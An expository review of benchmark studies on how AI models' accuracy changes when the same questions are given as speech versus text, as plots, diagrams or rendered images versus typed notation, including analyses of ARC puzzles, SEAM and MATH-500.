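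### The same words, spoken and typed

The same two models reason worse from speech than from text on some tasks where only the words matter. Measuring that gap requires matched questions in speech and text.

*IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) simulates customer-service calls in which a voice agent leads a customer through a procedure such as an insurance claim. The customer interrupts mid-sentence to correct an address, change the subject or just say "mm-hm", and the tested model gives the agent's next reply. A judge model decides whether that reply advances the task better than one from GPT-4o Audio, and whether it recovers properly from the interruption, for example by not repeating what the customer has already heard.

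Salimi and colleagues ran 15 model configurations twice on the benchmark's 428 interruptions, once with the customer's turns as synthetic speech and once with transcripts. For six Gemini configurations, scores averaged 0.7 points lower with speech than with text on advancing the task and 0.1 points lower on recovery, and a statistical test supported treating the speech and text scores as equal to within 2 points. For nine configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scores were 7.9 points lower with speech on advancing the task and 6.2 points lower on recovery.

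Speech did not beat text in any of the 15 configurations, which is to be expected when the speech is only a synthesiser reading the written words aloud. The encouraging part of the result comes from one company's models. Salimi and colleagues could not include OpenAI's audio models because they do not accept text-only input.

When a customer says "mm-hm", the agent should carry on with its sentence. IHBench also found that the Gemini 2.5 models did so 62% to 68% of the time, but the newer Gemini 3 models did so only 13% to 32% of the time. The Gemini models did equally well overall with speech and with transcripts, so the problem probably lies mostly in how they respond rather than in how they process sound. A text test that included interruptions might have caught much of it.

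Technical vocabulary makes speech recognition harder. For *S3-Bench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted 1,980 college-level science questions from text benchmarks and had a synthesiser read them aloud. They checked the pronunciation of specialist terms by hand, because scientists often say abbreviations in ways the spelling doesn't suggest. For example, they often say BRCA, part of the names of two genes linked to breast cancer, as a word rather than as four letters. Kimi-Audio made the fewest transcription errors of the downloadable speech models, with a word error rate of 9.6%, but its error rate on rare technical terms was 36.2%.

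Liu and colleagues also compared speech models with the text models they were built from. MiMo-Audio answered 43.0% of the spoken questions correctly, while MiMo-7B-Base answered 58.8% of the typed ones correctly. Some of the 16-point difference may come from the extra training that turned MiMo-7B-Base into MiMo-Audio, rather than from the switch to spoken questions.

A pipeline allows a cleaner comparison because the same language model answers both the spoken and the typed questions. When the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the questions for the text model Qwen3-8B, the pipeline scored 60.4%, compared with 61.8% for Qwen3-8B on the typed questions. The difference was small even though Whisper had an error rate of 44% on the technical terms, so Qwen3-8B must often have worked out the meaning from context. The recordings evidently contained nearly everything it needed. The larger losses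 of the speech models probably reflect how they process speech, or the effects of their additional training, more than any lack of information in the sound.

### One type of puzzle

An average can hide large differences between tasks. Hsu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal 1,000 reasoning questions as both synthetic speech and typed text. A quarter were "web of lies" puzzles, in which one person tells the truth and each person after that says whether the previous one does. The model has to decide whether the last person is truthful. The other questions were about following directions, adjective order and whether statements about sport were plausible.

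The researchers then tried more structured prompts. For the puzzles, they told the model to list the people, write down each claim and work through the claims in order. They used different step-by-step prompts for the other tasks. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly.

| Task | Speech, ordinary prompt | Text, ordinary prompt | Speech, structured prompt | Text, structured prompt |
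|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | 52.8 | 86.8 | 69.2 | 95.6 |
| Directions | 58.0 | 52.8 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| Adjective order | 73.2 | 72.0 | 62.4 | 83.2 |
| Sport | 55.6 | 56.4 | 61.6 | 77.6 |
| All four | 59.9 | 67.0 | 68.4 | 84.3 |

With ordinary prompts, the puzzles account for all of Qwen's 7.1-point gap. They make up a quarter of the questions, so their 34-point gap adds 8.5 points to the average. The total gap is smaller because Qwen did better with speech than with text on two of the other tasks. For Phi-4, the puzzles account for 10.2 of the 13.1 points.

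The structured prompt raised Qwen's accuracy on the spoken puzzles by 16.4 points and Phi-4's by 24.4 points (from 50.8% to 75.2%). Hsu and colleagues conclude that the models already had the ability but didn't use it when the puzzles were spoken. They think the encoder blurs details of the sound, so the model loses track of who made which claim. Misheard names alone don't seem to explain the gap, since replacing every name in the typed puzzles with a random string lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 3.6 points.

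They also found that Phi-4 wrote out its reasoning for typed puzzles, but 97% of its responses to spoken ones were under 30 characters long. A simpler explanation for part of its gap may be that it answered the spoken puzzles without working through them. That explanation fits Qwen less well, since telling it to think step by step added only 2.4 points.

Better prompts didn't close the gap overall either. They helped Qwen more with typed questions than with spoken ones, so its average gap grew from 7.1 to 15.9 points, and large gaps appeared on adjective order and sport. One type of puzzle therefore explains the gap only under the ordinary prompts. A tester who used only those prompts would have concluded that speech barely hurt performance on the other tasks.

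### When only the instruction is spoken

Most of these comparisons used synthetic speech, which is clearer than human speech. For *Do What I Say*, Züfle, Papi and colleagues (2026) had 19 people record instructions on their own phones and laptops. The recordings cover nine tasks in 11 languages, and each has a typed version with the same words. The researchers used them to test Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal.

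In some tasks, only the instruction changed form. For example, the models always received the passage for translation as text. When the instruction to translate it was spoken instead of typed, Qwen's translation quality score fell from 81.4 to 71.0, and Phi-4's from 77.2 to 47.0. When the instruction to summarize typed text was spoken, Qwen lost only about one point.

Phi-4 failed completely at transcribing a recording when the instruction to do so was also spoken. Its word error rate rose from 17% to 332%. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts words that nobody said. Background noise or unclear speech is unlikely to be the main cause of such failures, since Whisper could transcribe the instructions fairly well.

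The difference almost disappeared when the model had to answer in speech. Only Qwen could do this, and only in English. It scored 72.1 on speech-to-speech translation with either kind of instruction. Züfle and colleagues conclude that tests with typed instructions overestimate speech models. Their evidence supports this for two small models, but the Gemini results in IHBench suggest it may not hold for stronger ones.

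An instruction's wording sometimes mattered more than whether it was typed or spoken. When Qwen read a text aloud, its word error rate was 8% with a basic instruction and 49% with an informal one, averaged over typed and spoken instructions. Switching from typed to spoken instructions lowered the rate only from 30.1% to 28.5%.

### Separating the sound from the wording

People phrase things differently when they talk than when they write. They abandon sentences, correct themselves and join several thoughts together. Tests that give a model the same words as speech and as text miss the drop in performance that this causes.

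*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of wording by keeping everything as text. A small language model rewrote benchmark questions in the style of casual speech, and five open models answered both versions. The rewriting lowered accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average. A more formal style, like that of a prepared talk, lowered it by roughly half as much.

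Filler words such as "um" and "like" were not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Adding them to the original questions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but removing them from the casual versions did not help, and accuracy stayed 4.8 points below its level on the originals. Most of the loss must therefore come from the changed sentence structure.

Dictation software can add to the problem by rewriting what someone said before the model receives it. When Hu and colleagues simulated a tool that compresses speech into concise prose, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell by 26 points. The tool sometimes changed the question. Across all six benchmarks, the average loss was 24% of the original accuracy for all items and 15% for the items that a judge model considered unchanged.

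The effect also depended on the type of question. On arithmetic and programming, where the model has to construct an answer, the spoken versions lowered scores by six to seven points more than typical typing errors did. On multiple-choice questions, there was no clear difference. S3-Bench shows a similar pattern with real audio input. MiMo-Audio scored 53.4% on spoken multiple-choice questions, compared with 67.8% for its text predecessor on typed ones. On open questions the gap was wider, at 12.8% compared with 32.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that clues in the answer options help a model recover from what it misheard. A multiple-choice test may therefore understate how much speech lowers performance in ordinary conversation.

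The two costs can be written as parts of one total. Let s(w, m) be a model's score with wording w in modality m. The cost of speaking a question instead of typing it is then

s(written, text) − s(spoken, audio) = [s(written, text) − s(spoken, text)] + [s(spoken, text) − s(spoken, audio)].

Hu and colleagues measured how much spoken wording lowers scores, while IHBench kept the customer's words the same and measured how much the audio signal lowers them. The 4.6 points lost in Hu and colleagues' study can't be added to the 7.9 points that open-weight models lost in IHBench, because the models, tasks and scoring methods all differ. To measure the total loss, a researcher would have to give one model the same questions as written text, as a transcript of people asking them aloud, and as the recordings. Real recordings would also improve on Hu and colleagues' spoken versions, which a language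 model wrote.

Extra reasoning may not prevent spoken wording from lowering a model's scores. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 164 arithmetic problems with its reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning eliminated the 7.3-point loss from randomly replaced letters but reduced the loss from casual speech only slightly, from 6.4 to 5.5 points. The loss from compressed speech grew from 27.0 to 33.5 points. This is one small model on one set of problems, and stronger models may do better. The Gemini models' equal scores in IHBench aren't evidence that they do, because both versions of that test used the same conversational wording.

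## When the same data can be numbers, notation or a picture, which form works best?

Much structured data has no single natural form. A doctor can look at a heart signal as a curve or as a list of voltages, and a chemist can write a molecule as a string of letters or draw its atoms and bonds. Several studies have given models the same data as pictures and as text. Pictures mostly helped with overall shape and text with exact detail, but there are enough exceptions that a tester can't safely assume either pattern will hold.

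### Number series and plots

In *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models* (2024), Daswani, Bellaiche and colleagues compared plots with typed numbers as input for time series, which are measurements in order of time. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family.

Some of the tasks used artificial data. In the simplest, the model received between 50 and 2,500 points, with varying amounts of noise, and had to say whether they followed a linear, quadratic, cubic, exponential or periodic curve. In others, it had to count the clusters in a set of points, or pick which of four curves was the derivative (the rate of change) of another. The real data came mainly from motion sensors. The model had to use 15 seconds of readings to tell a fall from a near fall or ordinary movement, or to identify whether the wearer was sitting, standing, walking, cycling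 or using stairs.

Plots did better in 38 of 42 comparisons, but the size of the gain varied widely. When the task was to name the curve, the median gain was 46 percentage points for GPT-4o and only 4 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose gain could be due to chance. In fall detection with ten worked examples, plots raised the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms) by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

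Pictures did not always work better. When every candidate derivative was a straight line, so the model had to compare exact slopes, GPT-4o did 17 points worse with plots unless it also received worked examples. Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly worse with a bar chart than with a table when the data covered only 30 days of exercise.

Plots probably help partly because they take fewer tokens than the same data written as numbers. A motion sensor that records six signals 128 times a second produces 11,520 numbers in 15 seconds, and each number takes several tokens. Google's service counted a small image as 258 tokens, however many points it showed. One activity question, including its worked examples, filled nearly 128,000 tokens as text and cost about $0.32 to send to GPT-4o. The same question cost about $0.03 with 50 plots in place of the numbers.

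A plot also shows shape directly. To find a rise in a list of numbers, a model has to combine values spread over thousands of tokens, while in a plot the rise is a sloping line that crosses a few neighbouring patches. A plot is less precise than the numbers, though. If a plot 400 pixels high covers values from 0 to 100, each pixel spans a quarter of a unit, so 71.0 and 71.1 look the same.

The comparison on sensor data changed the information as well as the format. The plots blurred exact values, and Daswani and colleagues had to thin out the typed readings to fit them into GPT-4o's context window, the maximum amount of input it can take at once. Neither format matched an older classifier built for the task. GPT-4o with plots caught 92% of falls and correctly dismissed 81% of the other recordings, while the classifier achieved 96% on both.

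A more recent comparison found smaller gains from plots. Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, had a language model generate templates for multiple-choice questions about heart recordings. They gave models 197 of these questions with either a plot or the values written to three decimal places. Guessing would score 25%. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, answered 49.7% correctly from plots and 42.1% from numbers. GPT-4o scored 41.6% and 40.1%, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 41.1% and 39.1%.

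Gemma's gap is 15 questions, GPT-4o's is three and Qwen's is four. With so few questions, two unrelated runs could easily differ by five points by chance, so only Gemma's result is more than weak evidence, and even that evidence is modest. In one question, the model had to say which of two heartbeats had the wider main spike, a sign of slow electrical conduction. GPT-4o answered correctly from the plots but not from the numbers.

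The resolution of the plot affected GPT-4o's score more than the choice between a plot and typed numbers. It scored 44.2% with sharp plots but 31.0% with coarse ones, well below its score with typed numbers. A claim that plots work better than numbers is therefore incomplete unless it gives the resolution.

### Does a plot add anything to the numbers?

*CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing short descriptions of time series on subjects such as air quality, crime and retail sales. The models normally received both the numbers and a plot. When the researchers removed the plot, most models' descriptions barely changed, and their numerical accuracy sometimes improved.

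This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the models still had the numbers. It shows that adding a plot helped little on this task, not that numbers are the better form. Zhou and colleagues also found that the models attended mostly to the plot's axis labels and titles. Printing the data values on the plot raised the share of correctly stated averages by 8 to 18 points in five open models, which evidently got more from the digits than from the curve.

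CaTS-Bench also directly compares plots with typed numbers. A model receives a series of only six values and the time of the first, and has to find the value at a later time. Seven of eight models did better with the plot alone than with the numbers alone, and the eighth did equally well with both. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 58.7% with the plot and 46.7% with the numbers. This is unexpected because the task requires an exact value and the list is short, which should suit typed numbers.

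The result is based on 75 questions, so GPT-5.1's gap is nine questions. The researchers had also discarded questions that another model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, answered correctly. If that model was given the numbers, the remaining questions may be unusually hard in typed form. The models may still be poor at reading plots. In the same benchmark, they all scored close to chance when picking the plot that matched a written description and a series, while people were nearly perfect.

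### Grid puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Testers usually type the grids as digits, with one digit for each of ten colours. Here is a small grid in both forms, where 0 is black, 2 is red and 4 is yellow:

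| As digits | As a picture |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 0 | ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛ |
| 0 2 2 2 0 | ⬛🟥🟥🟥⬛ |
| 0 2 0 2 0 | ⬛🟥⬛🟥⬛ |
| 0 2 2 2 0 | ⬛🟥🟥🟥⬛ |
| 0 0 0 0 4 | ⬛⬛⬛⬛🟨 |

Both columns describe the same 25 cells, but a person sees the red ring much faster in the picture. A language model receives the digits as a single sequence, so the red cell directly above the hole comes five places before the hole, not counting commas or brackets. In a grid 30 cells wide, it would come 30 places before.

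*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) split solving ARC puzzles into two steps. The model first saw the examples as digits or as images and wrote down a rule, then applied the rule to the new grid. The table shows the percentage of 400 puzzles each model solved.

| Model | Rule from digits, applied to digits | Rule from images, applied to digits | Rule from images, applied to images |
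|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Using images to find the rule raised scores by an average of 3.2 points, but using them to apply the rule lowered scores by an average of 14.3 points by these figures (the paper's text gives 15.0). Zhang and colleagues explain that a model looking at a large grid may confuse a cell with its neighbours, which matters little for spotting a pattern but makes an answer wrong when every cell has to be right. In one puzzle, GPT-4o inferred from the digits that it should select the most frequent number, but correctly inferred from the images that it should keep the large connected blocks.

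The gain from images is small, at 12 to 14 puzzles per model, and it may not come from the images alone. In the second step, the model received the examples again as digits, along with its rule. A model that had derived its rule from images had therefore seen the examples in both forms and could use the digits to correct anything it had misread, while a model that had derived its rule from digits had seen only digits.

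### Right answers and right rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues used ConceptARC, an easier set of 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as inside and outside, or top and bottom. They asked each model for its rule as well as its answer, and judged by hand whether the rule expressed the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind.

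The table shows percentages of all puzzles, for models that could run Python code. The figures for rules found from digits combine the shares that Beger and colleagues report separately for right and wrong answers.

| Model | Correct answer, digits | Correct answer, images | Intended rule, digits | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | 57 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | 57 | 14.4 |
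| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | 46 | 23.5 |

People who saw the puzzles as images answered 73% correctly. When given the puzzles as digits, o3 scored slightly higher than they did, but it scored far lower when given images. Without Python, it solved only 5.6% of the image versions. As with the protein gel, code probably helped by turning much of the picture back into numbers.

When the input changed from digits to images, o3's score fell 46 points on answers but only 17 on rules, and Gemini's fell 55 and 23. Much of these two models' loss on answers therefore came from misreading details of the grid or from errors made after finding the rule. Claude, by contrast, lost 43 points on rules and mostly failed to find them.

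Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or a slightly misplaced object, in about half of o3's image puzzles and 77% of Gemini's. The models also had to type their answers as digits in both conditions, so in the image version they had to translate colours into numbers. The human participants didn't have to do this because they drew their answers in a grid editor.

The size of the answer seems to matter too. When given images, o3 solved 53% of the counting puzzles, whose answers are often a single short row, but 23% of the puzzles that required removing stray marks and reproducing the rest of the grid. People found the second kind easier, solving 89% of them compared with 61% of the counting puzzles.

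All three models stated the intended rule more often when they saw digits, so these results don't support the idea that images are better for finding rules. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better with image-based rules in Zhang and colleagues' study. The difference could be because models in that study saw the examples again, this time as digits, or because Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers and did not judge the rules themselves.

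Representing colours as digits introduces patterns the colours don't have, such as a numerical order. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Other such rules gave the right answer by luck. About 27% of the correct answers that o3 and Gemini gave from digits came with a rule that was wrong or unintended. For people the figure was about 7%, although the researchers couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the human rules.

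Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and & and tested GPT-5.2 on the original ARC puzzles. Across two runs, its score fell from 77–81% to 63–67%, even though the puzzles were the same and still given as text. The researchers suspect that the model did better with digits because it had trained on ARC puzzles that used them. A comparison between text and images can therefore depend on which symbols the text uses.

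Even the lower of those scores is well above o4-mini's best score in the two-step experiment, 45.5%, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2. The older scores are useful for comparing forms of input, but they are a poor guide to how well current models solve grid puzzles.

### Chess, chemistry, music and graphs

Writing colours as digits is a convention of one puzzle set, but some fields have both a text notation and a standard picture that experts already use. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, wrote 3,200 multiple-choice questions about four such fields and gave them to 21 models:

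- In chess, the text is FEN, a line of characters that records where each piece stands, and the picture is a board.
- In chemistry, the text is a SMILES string, such as CCO for ethanol, and the picture is a diagram of the molecule.
- In music, the text is ABC notation, which writes notes as letters, and the picture is sheet music.
- In graph theory, which studies networks of points joined by lines, the text is a table of 0s and 1s that records which points are connected, and the picture is a drawing of the network.

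These pictures are a stricter test of visual skill than rendered text, because a model can't solve them just by recognising printed words. The table shows the percentage of questions that three of the models answered correctly.

| Field | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, image | Claude Opus 4.1, text | Claude Opus 4.1, image | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, text | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 | 80.6 | 71.8 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
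| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 57.5 | 55.9 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 58.1 | 34.8 | 42.5 | 34.1 |
| Graphs | 79.1 | 68.4 | 97.4 | 39.4 | 64.7 | 41.4 |

All 21 models did better with text than with images in music, and 19 did in both chemistry and graphs. Tang and colleagues describe chemistry as roughly even or slightly better with images, but their own numbers don't support this. Chess was the only area where most models did better with images, though all five Claude models still did better with text.

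The difference may come from how each form lays out the information. The table for a graph gives every possible connection its own entry, while a drawing requires the model to follow a line past others that cross it. FEN is less convenient because it uses digits to count empty squares, so "4P3" means four empty squares, a white pawn and three more empty squares. To find which pieces share a column, a model has to count along every row, whereas a picture of the board shows the columns directly. Familiarity may also matter, since training data can include many chess game records.

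Tang and colleagues point to errors in how models take in each form. Tokenizers often split SMILES strings in places that make no chemical sense. For example, they may produce the token "([", which joins the start of a branch to the start of a bracketed atom. FEN has similar problems, but the commas in a graph's table keep its entries separate.

Bad splitting is probably not the main cause of errors, though. When the researchers split the chess strings one piece at a time for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, its accuracy went from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that having learned from the original tokens cancelled out any benefit. The chemistry results also don't fit the splitting explanation well, since most models did better with the badly split strings than with the diagrams.

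The researchers found that models given images of graphs invented connections when a boundary between two patches fell near a point where lines crossed. Changing the resolution altered scores by at most 1.6%, which suggests that low resolution was not a major cause of errors, although the researchers had shrunk the sheet music to fit a square of 400 by 400 pixels.

A model that understood both notations equally well should also give the same answers to both, including the same wrong ones. GPT-5 gave matching answers to 62.7% of the questions. To interpret that figure, suppose that its answers in the two forms were unrelated, with accuracies p and q, and that its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. They would then match on a share of the questions equal to

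pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3.

GPT-5's overall accuracy was 80.4% with text and 63.2% with images. If its answers to the two versions were independent, they would be expected to match on 53% of the questions. The actual rate is only about ten points higher, and some of that excess must come from questions that are easy in any form. Claude Opus 4.1's answers matched on 57.5% of the questions, compared with an expected 50% by the same calculation. These models seem to have solved the two versions largely as separate problems.

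### Combining the forms

If each form suits a different step, a model might do best by switching between them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ARC puzzles. After a model had answered a puzzle in digits, they drew its answer as an image and had the same model check it against the examples. If the check failed, the model tried again, for up to three rounds. This raised GPT-4o's score from 8.25% to 12.0%, while checking in digits raised it only to 8.75%. For o4-mini, which started at 42.25%, image checks gave 44.75% and digit checks 43.25%. When the models also worked out the rules from images, before answering in digits and checking with images, o4-mini reached 46.75% and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 35.0% to 42.25%.

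Giving a model both the numbers and a plot can raise or lower its score. On the six-value lookup task in CaTS-Bench, the open model InternVL3-38B scored 33.3% with numbers, 46.7% with a plot and 76.0% with both. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 57.3% with the plot alone to 34.7% with both.

SEAM shows the same split. GPT-5 answered 99.9% of the graph questions correctly when it had both the table and the drawing. If its errors in the two forms were unrelated, it would have answered about 93% of the questions correctly in at least one form, so it probably did more than pick the better of two answers. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse with both (93.6%) than with the table alone (97.4%).

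A picture is therefore the better first choice when a task depends on the overall shape of a long series, or when a model needs to check whether a finished grid looks right. Text is better when the model has to copy many cells exactly, read sheet music or trace connections in a network. The results of the two grid studies conflict on which form is better for finding a rule. Researchers could resolve this by showing each model the examples in one form only and scoring the rule separately from the answer.

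## How much reasoning is lost when a typed problem is shown as an image?

A drawing of a molecule or a page of sheet music tests both whether a model can interpret a picture and whether it can reason. Rendered text is an image of the typed problem, so the model only has to read the words before it can reason.

*TokenSwap* replaced words in typed questions with pictures, which lowered the accuracy of 42 models by an average of 19.6 percentage points. The loss was much smaller with images of the written words, and adding blank white images to the typed questions changed accuracy by no more than a point. Most of the original loss therefore came from recognising what the pictures showed, and comparatively little from having images in the input.

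### Splitting the loss into two parts

Even with rendered text, a model can fail because it misreads the problem or because it reasons badly about a problem it has read correctly. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) uses a transcript control to separate the two. Models received MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, both as typed text and as images. In a third condition, the model copied out the text in the image and then solved its own copy as a typed problem.

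Let T be the model's accuracy on the typed problems, C its accuracy on its own copies and I its accuracy on the images. The total loss is then

T − I = (T − C) + (C − I).

The first term is how much the model loses by working from its copy instead of the original, so it is large when the copies contain serious errors. The second is how much the model loses by solving the problem directly from the image instead of from its copy. The table shows results as percentages averaged over three runs.

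| Model | Typed (T) | Own copy (C) | Image (I) | T − C | C − I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.07 | 44.73 | 37.27 | 0.34 | 7.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.87 | 52.93 | 39.93 | −2.06 | 13.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.80 | 64.80 | 58.27 | −1.00 | 6.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.53 | 76.40 | 70.87 | −0.87 | 5.53 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 10.94 points in total. It scored 2.06 points higher with its own copies of the problems than with the originals, then lost 13.00 points when it had to read and solve in one go. The 2.06-point gain is only about ten problems, so it could be chance, but copying errors clearly didn't lower the model's score much.

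Lau and colleagues call the second term a "reasoning-access gap", meaning that the model can do the reasoning but doesn't apply it to what it sees. That may be too strong, because a model may read more carefully when it only has to copy the text than when it also has to solve the problem. Some of the 13 points could therefore still come from misreading.

The researchers also told the models to describe the image in detail before solving the problem, all in one response. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 39.93% to 52.13%, slightly above its score on the typed problems, but changed the other three models' scores by less than half a point.

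### Wrong answers after correct reading

Lau and colleagues report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to the images came on problems it had copied correctly. This is not strong evidence against misreading as the cause, because the model copied 484 of the 500 problems (97%) correctly. If copying had nothing to do with solving, about 97% of the wrong answers would fall on those problems.

The model solved 351 of the 484 problems it copied correctly, or 72.5%, compared with 75.5% of the full set when typed. The difference is larger for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which solved 191 of the 466 problems it copied correctly, or 41%, compared with 51% of the full set when typed. Both models seem to do worse with images even when they can read them, though the comparison isn't exact because the miscopied problems may be harder than average.

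Misreading may still explain part of the loss. Qwen3-VL-8B solved only 5 of the 16 problems it miscopied. At its typed success rate, it would have solved about 12, adding 1.4 points and closing about a third of its gap in that run. But the transcript control suggests that copying errors did not lower its score, so the true share is uncertain.

In one published example, Qwen3-VL-8B solved a typed problem correctly but made a clear reasoning error when given the same problem as an image. The problem asks how many pairs of integers (a, b) satisfy |a + bi| ≤ 5, or equivalently, how many grid points lie within a distance of 5 from the origin. Given the image, the model restated the problem correctly and chose a sound method, but it counted seven possible values of b for a = 2 instead of nine, and its final total was 63 instead of 81.

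Other examples have little to do with mathematical ability. When asked in an image what power of 4 equals 8, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly found the exponent 3/2 but gave its final answer as 4 to the power 3/2. This counts as wrong, so the second term also includes failures to answer in the requested form.

### Results for newer models

The gap also appears in larger and newer models. Lau and colleagues tested three of them on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

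| Model | MATH-500, typed | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, typed | GPQA Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 76.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 77.8 |

The losses on MATH-500 look small partly because the models solve nearly every problem. Gemma4-31B lost only 2.7 points, but its error rate almost doubled, from 3.3% to 6.0%. The losses on GPQA Diamond were larger, though Gemini-3.6-Flash's 4.2-point loss is only about eight of the 198 questions. Without a transcript control, we can't tell from these scores whether the models misread formulas or reasoned less well.

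*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 30 models on 1,500 mostly multiple-choice questions, each presented both as typed text and as an image of that text. Two-thirds of the questions also come with a separate picture, which is the same in both versions. Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 1.6 points when the question was shown as an image (81.9% to 80.3%), while GPT-5.2 lost 11.7 (69.5% to 57.8%). A small open model, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, lost only 0.3 points, but another, NEO-9B-SFT, lost 31 and scored barely above chance.

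Larger models did not always lose less. The largest version of InternVL3.5, with 241 billion parameters, lost 13.7 points, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 9.1.

GPT-5.2's large loss is surprising because Sun and colleagues found almost none when they tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It scored 92.3% with typed questions and 90.9% with images. The 500 VISTA-Bench questions without pictures also come from MMLU, but on these GPT-5.2 fell from 83.2% with typed questions to 70.2% with images.

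Much of the difference may come from the print. By Liu and colleagues' count, 855 of the 1,500 questions use either a 9-point font or Brush Script, which imitates handwriting, and 186 use both. At the resolution they chose, one point equals one pixel, so a 9-point letter is at most about nine pixels high. Sun and colleagues used an ordinary font on a 1,280-by-720-pixel canvas. GPT-5.2's typed scores also differ between the two studies, so the choice of questions or the model's settings must have differed too. Its 11.7-point loss therefore comes from a mixture of easy and difficult print and can't be taken as its loss on a clean screenshot.

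### Do models reason less about images?

Sun and colleagues propose that models do worse on problems shown as images because they write out less of their reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 617 characters when the problems were typed and 32 when they were shown as images. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 30.7%.

In one problem, a hiker has covered six miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average four miles an hour overall. Qwen3-VL-8B worked out from the typed version that one hour remained for the last six miles and answered 6. When shown the same problem as an image, it wrote only "12".

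When Qwen3-VL-8B copied out the GSM8K problems from images and solved its copies in a separate step, it scored 94.8%. That is 1.2 points higher than its score on the typed problems and 64.1 points higher than its score when it solved them directly from the images. The pattern matches the MATH-500 results, but the gap between copies and images is more than ten times as large as the same model's gap on MATH-500.

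Lau and colleagues considered the same explanation and found that the gap remained even when responses to images were no shorter. On MATH-500, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 949 tokens for typed problems and 985 for images, but scored 4.7 points lower on the images.

Differences in the instructions probably explain much of the disagreement. Lau and colleagues told the models to reason step by step. Sun and colleagues asked for "only the final answer" between two markers and didn't ask for any reasoning. A model could still reason before the first marker, but it could easily interpret the instruction as a request for the answer alone.

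When Sun and colleagues added the line "Please think step-by-step" to the image, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 30.7% to 87.0%, recovering 56 of the 63 points it had lost. The remaining loss of 6.6 points is close to the 4.7 that Lau and colleagues measured for the same model on other problems. The match is only approximate, because the runs with and without the extra line also differed in some technical settings. Still, the two studies are fairly consistent. Missing reasoning accounts for the huge losses, and the model still loses several points when it does write out its reasoning.

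Large losses were also less common than the Qwen3-VL-8B result suggests. Of the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested on GSM8K, only two lost more than a fraction of a point when the whole problem appeared as an image. Pixtral-12B, one of the other five, scored 3.8% with typed problems and 8.1% with images, but 73.2% once the image included the line about thinking step by step. The original prompt seems to have made it less likely to reason through a problem, whether typed or shown as an image.

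Where the instruction appeared could matter even more than its wording. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the image contained both the problem and the answer-format instruction, but only 4.5% when the problem was in the image and the instruction was typed. A tester who used only the second arrangement, which is how people usually ask about a picture, might have concluded that the model couldn't do arithmetic from images.

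Response length is also a poor measure of how much reasoning a response contains. InternVL3-8B wrote slightly more when GSM8K problems were shown as images than when they were typed (142 words compared with 131), but its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 42.5%. On MMLU, it often copied out the text in the image before answering, which lengthened its responses without adding reasoning.

This weakens Lau and colleagues' check too, because equal average lengths don't guarantee equal reasoning. They also cut off responses at 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses varied so much in length that some probably reached the limit. If this happened more often with images, it would account for part of the remaining loss.

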